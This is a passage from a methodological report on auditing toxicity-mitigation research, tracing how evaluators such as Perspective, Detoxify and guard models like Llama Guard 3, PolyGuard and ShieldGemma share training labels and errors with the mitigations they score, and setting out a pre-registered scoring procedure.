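Four of the five depend on Jigsaw's labels. A researcher who replaces Perspective with an open classifier may therefore still be relying on those labels, as happened when Saglam and Kalogerias rescored TIDE's output with Detoxify. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", so a mitigation that mostly stops a model from swearing would do well on it.

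Jigsaw's labels also differ from its published definition, which requires a comment to be both rude or unreasonable and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues report that the raters' instructions required only one of these conditions. Classifiers trained on the labels learn this looser rule, so an auditor should compare the annotation instructions as well as the published definitions.

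Two other popular evaluators were trained on text written for the purpose. One is LFTW, the usual name for the hate speech model from Dynabench, a benchmarking project that began at Meta. Annotators wrote many of its training examples to trick earlier versions of the model. The other is ToxiGen-RoBERTa, whose training text was generated by the language model GPT-3. Both are aimed more at hatred of particular groups than at general rudeness, so they are further from Jigsaw's data than most entries in the table, but they also measure something narrower.

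The data behind an evaluator's published accuracy needs tracing as well. For example, s-nlp/roberta_toxicity_classifier has a self-reported AUROC of 0.98 on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. This means that it scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one 98% of the time. As Hartmann and colleagues argue about Perspective, a classifier's high agreement with labels from the scheme it was trained on shows that it has learned the scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity.

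### Grades of separation

Once both lists are complete, the auditor can grade how far apart the mitigation and the evaluator are.

| Separation | What the test can expose | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier | Failure on new prompts or new models | All of the classifier's own errors |
| Different model, same labels | Quirks of one network or one training run | Wrong labels, kinds of toxicity missing from the texts, and the definition |
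| Different texts, same annotation scheme | Errors tied to one body of text | The definition, the instructions and any habits the labellers share |
| Different texts, labellers and definition | Errors that come from the labels or the definition | Errors from a shared base model, and texts that are hard for every classifier |

Changing only the model helps somewhat. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data rewarded partly different mistakes if they came from different pretraining runs. But every model trained on a set of labels will tend to repeat the labellers' mistakes. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments and a mitigation built from Civil Comments would be one step further apart, because they use different texts, though still the same kind of crowd labels. If an evaluator learned from several datasets and only one of them also went into the mitigation,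 the grade should be based on that shared dataset.

The more the training sources differ, the harder it is to interpret disagreement between two models about a mitigation, because models trained on different definitions of toxicity may both be right. If they were trained on the same labels, at least one is wrong by the standard of those labels.

Even the widest separation in the table leaves some shared errors. Nejadgholi and colleagues ran 280 sentences from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech classifiers, through s-nlp/roberta_toxicity_classifier, Detoxify's "unbiased" model and the TweetEval classifier. Half of the sentences call a protected group disgusting or something similar, and the other half condemn people who do. At most thresholds, all three classifiers flagged the majority of both halves. Averaged over every threshold, accuracy was 60% for the s-nlp classifier, 59%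 for Detoxify and 50% for TweetEval, where random guessing would score 50%.

The TweetEval classifier's training data has different texts, labellers and definitions from the other two, yet it makes the same mistake more often. A mitigation that led a model to write fewer condemnations of hatred could lower the scores from all three classifiers without removing any toxicity. The shared error could come from RoBERTa, the base model for all three, or the sentences could be hard to classify. An audit should therefore record the base model separately.

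The classifiers' errors diverged on a second set of sentences. Nejadgholi and colleagues wrote abusive and non-abusive sentences about unprotected groups, such as doctors and football players, using words that express negative emotions. For words of disgust, average accuracy was 92% for the s-nlp classifier and 87% for Detoxify, both trained on Jigsaw's labels, but only 64% for TweetEval, which was trained on different labels. TweetEval's different sources gave it different errors here, but also more of them, so an evaluator's separation from the mitigation's training sources has to be weighed against its accuracy.

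### Goodtriever and DExperts

Goodtriever's two collections come from the Jigsaw Unintended Bias dataset. A comment goes into the toxic collection if at least half of its annotators marked it toxic, and into the non-toxic collection if none did. Before the model writes a word, Goodtriever finds up to 1,024 stored passages in each collection that most resemble the text so far, and checks which word came next in each. If z stands for the model's own scores for every possible next word, and z⁺ and z⁻ for the scores from the non-toxic and toxic collections, the word is drawn from

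softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and α sets the strength of the intervention. A word becomes likelier if it tends to follow similar passages in non-toxic comments, and less likely if it follows them in toxic ones. Each of these adjustments goes back to a crowd worker's label. DExperts has the same structure, except that its helper models supply the two sets of scores.

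Published accounts disagree about the source of DExperts' training labels. Hartmann and colleagues say the labels came from Perspective scores. Suau and colleagues say the method learned from the Jigsaw dataset, and Pozzobon and colleagues list a version trained on all of the Jigsaw data. The second account is more likely to be right, since both of those teams ran the method themselves. The difference affects the grade because, if Perspective had made the labels, a test with Perspective would use the same classifier that labelled the training data. With crowd labels, DExperts and Perspective share only Jigsaw's annotation scheme and possibly some of the same comments.

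Both methods were tested with Perspective, and the code released with DExperts sends its continuations there for scoring. Pozzobon and colleagues used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each. GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity fell from 0.39 to 0.22 with Goodtriever and to 0.21 with DExperts. Since both methods draw on Jigsaw comments, the audit gives no reason to think that Perspective favours either. However, the size of both reductions is open to doubt, because Perspective may miss toxic text that Jigsaw's raters also missed.

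DAPT, a competing method that Gehman and colleagues tested, had even closer ties to the evaluator because it uses Perspective scores to choose low-toxicity documents for further training. It still reached only 0.27, so sharing a source with the evaluator doesn't guarantee a good result, though it can inflate one.

The audit should also record the version of Perspective used. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the old outputs of several rivals because Perspective's scores tend to fall as Jigsaw updates it. Hartmann and colleagues note that the number of RealToxicityPrompts prompts labelled toxic fell by 49% when researchers rescored the dataset with a later version. Even when two versions disagree substantially, one isn't a held-out check on the other, because both apply Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

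In a side experiment in the Goodtriever paper, Pozzobon and colleagues built two much smaller collections from Jigsaw comments, one with the human labels and one with labels from Perspective. Each had roughly 600,000 toxic and 900,000 non-toxic tokens. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.39 to 0.22 with the human labels, the same as with the full collections, and to 0.18 with Perspective's labels. The reduction was about a quarter larger with Perspective's labels, although only the labeller had changed, apart from small differences in which comments were sampled.

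Pozzobon and colleagues call this result surprising. It could mean that Perspective labels comments more consistently than a handful of crowd workers do, which would give cleaner collections and less toxic text. It could also mean that the collections now matched Perspective's judgments of toxicity, mistakes included, and that Perspective gave the text lower toxicity scores for that reason. The published scores fit both explanations. An evaluator with no link to Jigsaw could help to separate them, because cleaner collections should lower its scores too, while a better match to Perspective's mistakes should not. Pozzobon and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that Perspective's definition of toxicity shaped both the collections and the evaluation.

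The sources overlap further in the paper's tests of "continual" mitigation, which add comments about one demographic group after another. The toxic collection and the prompts, 200 toxic comments per group, came from the same Jigsaw dataset. Perspective then scored the output, so Jigsaw's judgements shaped the method, the prompts and the scores.

### Whispering Experts

Suau and colleagues examined their evaluator more carefully than most researchers do, and they published the comparison that led them to choose it. Their 2024 paper tests seven models, from GPT2-XL with 1.5 billion parameters to Falcon-40B. These models are old now, but the problem with the choice of evaluator does not depend on which models are tested.

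The method, AurA, begins with 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw's 2018 collection of Wikipedia comments. The researchers run each sentence through the model and record every neuron's highest activation. They treat that number as a toxicity score and compute the neuron's AUROC on the two groups of sentences. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.5 or less stays as it is. AurA multiplies the output of every other neuron by

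2(1 − AUROC).

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half its output, and one that detected toxicity perfectly would keep none. In practice, the neurons that detected toxicity best kept between 20% and 30%.

Perspective could change or disappear without notice, so Suau and colleagues wanted to replace it with a public classifier. They measured how well seven candidates agreed with Perspective, and checked the candidates' training sources to avoid overlap with the sentences they had used to select the neurons. They chose s-nlp/roberta_toxicity_classifier, which agreed most with Perspective (kappa = 0.66).

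But their own table lists Jigsaw's 2018, 2019 and 2020 datasets as this classifier's training data, and the neurons came from the 2018 dataset, so the evaluator and the mitigation do share a source. The check may have ruled out shared sentences, but it can't have ruled out shared labellers or a shared definition of toxicity. In the grades above, this counts as a different model trained on the same labels. The AUROC of 0.98 that the paper cites in the classifier's favour also equals the figure its creators obtained on Jigsaw's own test set.

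The candidates with other training sources agreed less with Perspective. The table gives the share of texts that each flagged and its kappa, both from Suau and colleagues. Perspective flagged 55.7%. The last two columns are calculated from these figures and assume that every classifier scored the same texts.

| Candidate's training data | Flagged | Kappa with Perspective | Highest possible kappa | Share of its flags that Perspective also flagged |
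|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw 2018, 2019 and 2020 (chosen) | 41.2% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 97% |
| OLID tweets | 75.6% | 0.47 | 0.58 | 70% |
| Thirteen hate speech datasets | 17.1% | 0.15 | 0.28 | 79% |
| hate_speech18 | 18.6% | 0.13 | 0.31 | 74% |
| MLMA, a multilingual hate speech dataset | 87.8% | 0.12 | 0.30 | 59% |
| Davidson's tweet dataset | 37.5% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 62% |
| Founta's tweet dataset | 6.0% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 60% |

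Two classifiers that flag different numbers of texts can't agree on all of them, which limits how high their kappa can be. The OLID classifier flagged 75.6% of texts and Perspective 55.7%, so they could at most both flag 55.7% and both pass 24.4%, for an agreement of 80.1%. Unrelated labels at those rates would agree 52.9% of the time, so kappa can't exceed (0.801 − 0.529)/(1 − 0.529), or 0.58. The OLID classifier's kappa of 0.47 is about four-fifths of that maximum. It flagged about 95% of the texts Perspective flagged and many that Perspective passed, so it behaved much like Perspective with a lower threshold.

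Apart from a difference in threshold, a low kappa may mean that the candidate measures a different construct, such as hate speech, or that it classifies this kind of text poorly. Hateful text is almost always rude or disrespectful, so if the candidate measures hate speech well, nearly everything it flags should also count as toxic. The last column should then be close to 100%, even if the candidate flags very little. It is 79% for the classifier trained on thirteen datasets, so a narrower construct could account for part of that classifier's low kappa.

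Perspective flagged 62% of the texts flagged by the classifier trained on Davidson's tweets and 60% of those flagged by the one trained on Founta's, only slightly more than the 56% it flagged overall. A narrower definition of toxicity can't explain this. These two classifiers seem to have transferred badly from tweets to the texts in this comparison, although Suau and colleagues call most of the candidates reasonable toxicity classifiers.

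Perspective also makes mistakes, and a better classifier would disagree with it wherever it is wrong. Measuring how much of the disagreement comes from each cause would require human labels for the same texts.

Suau and colleagues wanted a public stand-in for Perspective that would give similar results, so it was sensible to choose the classifier that agreed with it most. But that classifier is a poor choice for a held-out evaluator, because it is likely to share Perspective's errors, and it was the only candidate trained on Jigsaw's labels. The OLID classifier would have been a better second scorer for that purpose, because it was trained on different texts, labelled by different people under a different definition, and still agreed fairly closely with Perspective.

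By the chosen evaluator, AurA reduced toxicity by factors ranging from 1.3 for GPT2-XL to 2.2 for Mistral-7B. The paper also shows that toxic sentences became much less predictable to the modified models, but those sentences come from Jigsaw as well. HONEST, a benchmark that uses no Jigsaw labels, has models complete simple template sentences and counts hurtful words from a lexicon. All seven models improved on HONEST, but by less than on the classifier-based score. For Mistral-7B, the HONEST score fell by 15% and the classifier-based score by 54%. The gap may reflect the shared source, but HONEST also uses different prompts and catches only listed words, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

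An evaluator trained on the same source as the mitigation can still detect some of the mitigation's failures. When one model was told to write as a "combative, unethical, and foolish" person would, the Jigsaw-trained evaluator showed that AurA lowered the toxic rate only from 0.767 to 0.697, whereas AurA roughly halved the rate for hostile instructions in general. Suau and colleagues suggest that Jigsaw's toxic sentences may not cover those qualities, so AurA never identified the neurons for them.

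The strongest support for AurA comes from a human evaluation, which Suau and colleagues ran because their classifier tracked Perspective so closely. They used 100 prompts for each model and five annotators for each pair of continuations. On average, the annotators found the AurA version less toxic 35% of the time and the original less toxic 14% of the time, and saw no difference in the other 51%. The result was clearest for Falcon-7B, at 44% to 10%, and weakest for GPT2-XL, at 28% to 23%, which also had the smallest reduction as measured by the classifier. This is good evidence that AurA reduces toxicity, though the percentages measure how often the text improved and not by how much.

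The annotators were new labellers judging new texts, but they used Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. They were asked which continuation contained more "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language". If that definition leaves out a kind of harm, such as a politely worded slur, neither the classifier nor the annotators would have had much reason to count it.

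## Using guard models and language models as the held-out evaluator

Most common comment classifiers depend on Jigsaw's labels, so a researcher who wants an evaluator built on other labels may use a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy. A general-purpose language model can do the same job if its prompt contains the policy, and researchers call a model used this way a judge. Guard models and judges draw on different labels, but many of those labels came from other language models, so an audit of the evaluator's sources has to cover those models too.

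### From policy to label

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) prints the full template for a family of guard models of the same name. The input tells the model that it is a policy expert, then gives the user's question, the chatbot's response and one rule, for example that the chatbot shall not produce hate speech. It ends by asking whether the response violates the rule. The answer has to start with Yes or No, and the developers turn the likelihoods of those two words into a score:

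(exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α).

LL is the log likelihood of the word, and T and α are settings that make the score more or less extreme. In Google's tests, T was 1 and α was 0, so the score was the probability of Yes divided by the combined probability of Yes and No. If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.3 and No a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.33. The developers calculate a score for each of six harm types and use the highest as the overall result.

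Some guards return words instead of a score. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents one that indicates whether the user's request and the response are harmful, which policy categories each violates, and whether the response is a refusal.

Perspective, a comment classifier, scores a short text without its context, and Hartmann and colleagues say it ignores everything after the first 501 characters. The reply "They deserve it" is harmless after a question about lottery winners and vile after one about the victims of a massacre. Perspective would give it the same score both times, but a guard model that also receives the question could tell the two apart.

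The extra context can also distort a test. Many detoxification tests use toxic prompts, and a guard may flag a harmless continuation because of the prompt before it. One check is to rescore the same continuations with the prompt left blank. If the flagged share falls sharply, the guard was partly measuring the prompts, which a mitigation doesn't change.

Prompted judges have a known weakness in judging whether a response is harmful, which is what a held-out test needs to measure. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's labels for 500 items with the majority votes of human annotators. The labels matched for 92% of judgements about prompts and 95% of judgements about refusals, but for only 82% of judgements about whether a response was harmful. People also found harmful responses hard to judge. On the paper's test set, annotators' agreement about them was 0.50 on Fleiss'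 kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

### Four guards and their teachers

The next table compares the training sources of four guards. Rao and colleagues built the WildGuardMix dataset for their guard, WildGuard. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are collections of real conversations with chatbots, and HH-RLHF is a dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic.

| Guard | Training texts | Who or what labelled them | Base model |
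|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Not public for its two predecessors, according to Rao and colleagues | Not public for its two predecessors | Llama 3 family |
| WildGuard | 86,759 items, 87% of them synthetic, the rest from LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat, HH-RLHF and other safety datasets | GPT-4 for synthetic responses, OpenAI's Moderation API for real chats | A model with 7 billion parameters |
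| PolyGuard | 1.47 million items machine-translated from WildGuardMix, 0.43 million from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat | Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and WildGuardMix's existing labels | Qwen2.5 or Ministral |
| ShieldGemma | 10,500 examples chosen from 120,000 synthetic texts and 14,000 from HH-RLHF | Three human raters, by majority vote | Gemma 2 |

WildGuard and PolyGuard are the most closely related guard models, since about three quarters of PolyGuard's training examples are translations of WildGuard's data. Kumar and colleagues copied each English label to the translations, so one wrong label can recur in up to 17 languages. They had people check 50 items per language, but the checkers agreed only moderately about which texts were harmful (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.46).

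PolyGuard's training labels also came partly from Llama Guard 3. Kumar and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o assign policy categories to the English examples, using Llama Guard 3's own prompt for both. They resolved disagreements using Llama 3.1 405B and the existing WildGuardMix labels. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations. A researcher who scores outputs with PolyGuard and then checks the result with Llama Guard 3 or GPT-4o is therefore relying on a model that helped label PolyGuard's training data.

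ShieldGemma is the most independent of the four. It shares HH-RLHF with WildGuard, but Google's raters relabelled the examples under Google's policy. Its synthetic texts came from Gemini, so it would still be an awkward choice for testing a mitigation built with Gemini's output.

Newer guards can inherit these labels without using the older guards directly. The multilingual version of the guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) was trained on 1,055,192 prompt-response pairs from PolyGuard's training set. Its developers verified that this training set contains no pairs from PolyGuard's test set. This rules out memorised test items, but the new guard could still have learned any labelling mistakes that Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o made in PolyGuard's data.

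The same audit applies to a guard model and the mitigation it evaluates. If developers fine-tune a model on the safe responses in WildGuardMix, neither WildGuard nor PolyGuard is well separated from it. Under the grades of separation set out earlier, each guard would count at best as a different model trained on the same labels.

### Errors that language models share

Changing the labels leaves another source of shared error, because the evaluators are all language models trained on similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. It compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they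 had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

Choosing a model from another company removes only a few of these shared errors. On the first leaderboard, the agreement rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. But two models of average accuracy with neither in common still had an estimated agreement rate of about 40%. More accurate models also shared more errors, so replacing a weak judge with a strong one may reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones more alike.

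These percentages don't carry over directly to toxicity labels. A safe-or-unsafe label has only one wrong value, so two evaluators that are both wrong always agree, and the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same text. A third dataset in the same study is closer to this kind of judgement. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues rated 450 résumé-job pairs themselves for comparison. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, even between models from different companies.

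Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of shared mistakes that allows for accuracy. For simple right-or-wrong labels, it reduces to

k = (a − e)/(1 − e), with e = A₁A₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂),

where a is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and A₁ and A₂ are their accuracies. It looks like Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement now comes from the accuracies instead of the flag rates. The difference matters for the two invented pairs of classifiers from earlier, which both had 90.5% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. For the accurate pair, e is also 0.905, so k is 0. For the weaker pair, e is 0.68 and k is 0.70, which exposes the shared errors. Like the earlier measure of dependence, k requires human labels.

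Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Nine judges marked the answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 hard questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could be because better models resembled the judges more, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41%). The study is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

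A mitigation can create such a relationship if it trains a model on text that another model wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained "student" models on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. To measure the bias, Li and colleagues calculated how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of that rate and the rival judge's rate for the same student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate exceeds it by 10 points, or 20% of the average. The final score averages this excess over both judges' students.

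With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers of two Mistral students, the bias depended on how closely the judges were related to the teachers:

| Judges | Average bias |
|---|---|
| The teachers themselves | 23.6% |
| Other models from the same series as the teachers (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
| Models from a different series by the same companies (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.3, with both kinds of student. It was also much weaker, at 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between answers the student had already written. For toxicity, this suggests avoiding a judge that wrote the mitigation's training text and worrying less about one that only ranked examples.

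None of these three studies measured toxicity. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues relied mainly on exam questions with one right answer, and Li and colleagues used general requests to a chatbot. Their results make it plausible that two language models will miss the same veiled insults, or that a judge will be lenient towards a related model's hostile text, but they don't measure how often either happens. The effect could well be larger for toxicity than for exam questions, since Li and colleagues found less bias on mathematical questions than on writing, where more than one answer can be good.

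### "Unsafe" and "toxic" are different labels

A guard model's policy usually covers much besides toxicity. Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard share a list of categories that includes violent crimes, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, weapons, self-harm and elections. The list also includes hate, but it has no category for personal insults or profanity. ShieldGemma's policy does name harassment and profanity, but its developers generated synthetic data for only four of its six harm types, and profanity was not among them.

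Kumar and colleagues ran several evaluators on datasets of toxic or unsafe text and recorded the share each one flagged. The first dataset below contains Jigsaw comments, ToxicChat contains messages to a chatbot, and the other two come from research on language model safety.

| Evaluator | Jigsaw | ToxicChat | BeaverTails | Salad-Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 86% | 16% | 23% | 2% |
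| Llama Guard 3 | 27% | 27% | 53% | 29% |
| PolyGuard (Qwen, 7 billion parameters) | 83% | 98% | 91% | 97% |

Perspective caught most of the Jigsaw comments but almost none of Salad-Data, because a polite request for help with a crime isn't rude. Llama Guard 3 missed nearly three quarters of the Jigsaw comments. Yet PolyGuard, with the same categories, caught most of them, so the written policy alone doesn't predict what a guard will flag. (The figures cover only toxic or unsafe texts, and an evaluator that flagged everything would score 100%. PolyGuard's training data also resembles ToxicChat.)

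The mismatch can make an effective mitigation look useless. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are plain insults, 2% are hateful and 3% give dangerous advice. A perfect toxicity classifier flags the first two groups, or 12%, and a perfect guard with no category for insults flags the last two, or 5%. If a mitigation removes every insult and nothing else, the classifier correctly shows an 83% reduction and the guard correctly shows none. If a mitigation instead makes the model refuse dangerous requests but leaves it just as rude, the guard can show a reduction while the classifier shows none.

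Counting only the relevant categories, such as hate and harassment, removes dangerous advice from the total. It doesn't restore the missing insults, and it depends on the guard assigning the right category, which is harder than detecting that a text is unsafe. On Google's test data, GPT-4 also labelled 76% of the hate speech as harassment.

### Two guards on the same mitigation

In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) reduced toxicity in five models of 1 to 3 billion parameters by changing the layers that respond most differently to toxic and neutral text. They tested the mitigation with two guard models, which they describe as independent safety classifiers.

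Their first method, Meow2X, runs toxic and neutral prompts through a model and subtracts the average activations for the neutral prompts from those for the toxic ones. It then adds up the absolute differences in each layer, picks the layers with the highest totals, and scales down their output while the model writes. The second method, TRNE, changes the weights permanently. It selects layers by comparing gradients, which measure how strongly each layer affects the model's certainty about the next word. If k is the average toxic activation entering a layer's output weights W, and δ is the difference between the toxic and neutral averages, the new weights are

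W − α δkᵀ/(‖k‖² + ε),

where α is the strength of the edit and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An input that resembles k has its output shifted by about −αδ, while an input at right angles to k passes through unchanged.

Beniwal and Singh did not use either guard to find the layers. The toxic and neutral examples came from RealToxicityPrompts, sorted by Perspective score, and from ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences with neutral paraphrases. But they tried several numbers of layers and edit strengths, and used the guards' scores and perplexity to choose which settings to recommend, so neither guard was held out for those settings.

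These are the published results for TRNE when it edited the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each percentage is the share of outputs flagged as unsafe.

| Model | Layers, strength | Llama Guard 3 | PolyGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5, 2 | 0.4% → 0.0% | 28.2% → 24.8% | 29.9 → 30.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 5, 5 | 2.2% → 1.0% | 37.8% → 32.2% | 22.2 → 24.8 |
| TinyLlama | 10, 2 | 4.4% → 3.0% | 44.6% → 29.8% | 17.6 → 19.5 |
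| Qwen | 10, 5 | 2.6% → 2.6% | 44.8% → 38.2% | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 10, 20 | 2.2% → 0.0% | 39.8% → 0.0% | 22.2 → 9,297 |

In relative terms, Gemma's toxicity fell by 100% according to Llama Guard 3 and by 12% according to PolyGuard. Every reported percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which would fit a test of 500 outputs. If so, the "complete" elimination that Beniwal and Singh report for Gemma was a drop from two flagged outputs to none. In the next three rows, Llama Guard 3's counts would fall from 11 to 5, fall from 22 to 15 and stay at 13. Chance could easily account for all of these changes.

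PolyGuard's larger counts are more informative. If the outputs before and after count as separate samples, its drop is about five standard errors for TinyLlama and little more than one for Gemma. The two Llama 3.2 rows also give a sense of the noise, because PolyGuard flagged 37.8% of the unmodified model's outputs in one and 39.8% in the other. The last row shows that automatic scores can mislead, since both guards rated every output safe even though the perplexity shows that the model had stopped writing coherent text. The same settings also wrecked Gemma, but PolyGuard's rate for that model rose by 21 points.

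Before any edit, PolyGuard flagged between 10 and 70 times as many outputs as Llama Guard 3. When Llama Guard 3 flags 2.2% of outputs and PolyGuard flags 37.8%, Cohen's kappa can't exceed 0.07, even if PolyGuard flags everything that Llama Guard 3 does. The guards also gave opposite results for edits to the attention layers. PolyGuard's rate rose by 4.6 percentage points for TinyLlama and 3.6 for Llama 3.2, while Llama Guard 3's rate fell.

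Beniwal and Singh conclude that PolyGuard also penalises refusals and evasive answers. They don't report how many flagged outputs were refusals, and PolyGuard's design has a separate label for them. The difference in sensitivity on Jigsaw comments, 83% to 27%, is only threefold, so it probably explains at most part of the gap. Their PolyGuard prompt may also contribute. It contains questions about the user's request, the refusal and the response, followed by an instruction to give a single verdict of safe or unsafe, so some of the flags may reflect toxic user requests. PolyGuard's training labels could also play a part, since Kumar and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B tended to assign more violations when it settled disputes.

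The two guards are independent in the sense that they are separate programs with different base models, and neither was used to locate the layers. Their training sources aren't separate, because Llama Guard 3 helped to label PolyGuard's data. There is also no evidence that the guards are conditionally independent, since testing this would require human labels, which Beniwal and Singh didn't collect. Each guard is related to one of the models under test, because Llama Guard 3 belongs to the same family as Llama 3.2, and PolyGuard was built on Qwen2.5. Beniwal is also a co-author of PolyGuard, which doesn't bias its scores but is a reason to want a guard from other developers.

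The paper reports that Meow2X reduces toxicity by 25% on average, but its results table for that method lists only perplexity, so readers can't compare the guards. The best-supported finding is that PolyGuard flagged about a third fewer of TinyLlama's outputs after the edit, though the researchers had picked the setting partly because it produced that drop.

### Fixing the policy and the version

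Researchers can keep using the same version of a guard with public weights, which is a clear advantage over Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues note that rescoring old outputs with a later version of Perspective changed the ranking of 37 models in a well-known benchmark. Judges behind a company's API have the same problem. Li and colleagues had to switch to Gemini 2.0 for a follow-up experiment because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

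To repeat a test, a reader needs to know the guard model's exact version and whether its weights were compressed, as well as its name. Beniwal and Singh name PolyGuard-Qwen in their main text, but specify in the appendix that the weight-editing tests used PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol, which has half a billion parameters instead of 7 billion. On PolyGuard's own benchmark, the smaller version had an F1 score of 67 for detecting harmful responses and the larger one had 74 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). The tests also used Llama Guard 3 with its weights compressed to 8 bits.

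Researchers should also publish the exact wording of the policy prompt, whether the guard receives the user's prompt, which categories count as toxic, and what threshold turns a score into a label. They should settle all of this before scoring any outputs from the mitigated model. Rao and colleagues tried several prompts for GPT-4 and kept the one that performed best, which is reasonable when developing a judge. But doing this on the outputs under test would let a researcher choose the policy that makes the mitigation look most effective.

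A written policy can also reduce the mismatch between "unsafe" and "toxic". When Google tested ShieldGemma on OpenAI's moderation data, it replaced its own harm definitions with OpenAI's. A researcher could likewise give a guard or judge Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which would make disagreement with Perspective easier to interpret. But the evaluation would no longer test that definition, so it's worth scoring the same outputs again under a second policy written without reference to Jigsaw's.

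## Scoring the same outputs with several evaluators

A held-out evaluator with suitable training sources can still give a misleading result, for instance if its scores influence the choice of settings or if it and the construction classifier score different texts. Doing the work in the right order prevents most of these problems.

1. Build and tune the mitigation with the construction classifier alone, then freeze its weights, strength and all other settings.
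2. Write down the prompts, the evaluators and their versions, the thresholds, and the result that would count as a failure.
3. Generate continuations once from the unmitigated model, the mitigated model and any controls, with the same prompts, length limit and number of continuations.
4. Save the texts and score all of them with every evaluator, including the construction classifier.
5. Compare each evaluator's scores before and after the mitigation, prompt by prompt.

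If each evaluator scored a fresh set of continuations, some of the disagreement between evaluators would come from random differences between the sets. It also helps to score the mitigated and unmitigated texts in the same session, in mixed order. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label about 60,000 news comments twice, and 2.4% of the labels changed between the two runs. That noise is small compared with the effect of a mitigation that halves toxicity, but not compared with a drop of two percentage points in the toxic rate.

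*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows why to plan an analysis before running it. Zhou studied a statistic that describes how extreme a model's most toxic outputs are. Before the main run, Zhou fixed the sample size, the tolerances and the smallest difference worth reporting (0.10). A pilot with 2,000 prompts had suggested that the statistic differed by 0.28 between two versions of a model, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

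### How an evaluator stops being held out

An evaluator is no longer held out once researchers use its scores to choose which version of the mitigation to keep. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that all leave the model as toxic as before, and measures each toxic rate with a standard error of one percentage point. On average, the lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 1.9 points below the true rate, so the setting that produced it will appear to reduce toxicity when it doesn't.

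Scoring the chosen setting again on new prompts would remove that error. But some settings may also produce more toxic text of the kinds the evaluator misses, and choosing the lowest score favours those settings. They would keep that advantage on new prompts, because the evaluator would miss the same kinds of text there.

Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score has the same effect, and so does rewording a judge's prompt after a disappointing result. Replacing an evaluator because it showed no improvement is also selection, even if the mitigation stays the same. Researchers who want outside feedback during development can use two extra evaluators, one they run as often as they like and one they run only at the end. If they revise the mitigation after seeing the final scores, they need a new final evaluator.

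### Setting the thresholds

A score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing on two classifiers. In Yue and Vance's data, 7.6% of the comments were called toxic by at least half of the crowd raters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, gave the toxic answers a combined probability above 0.5 for 57.0% of the same comments.

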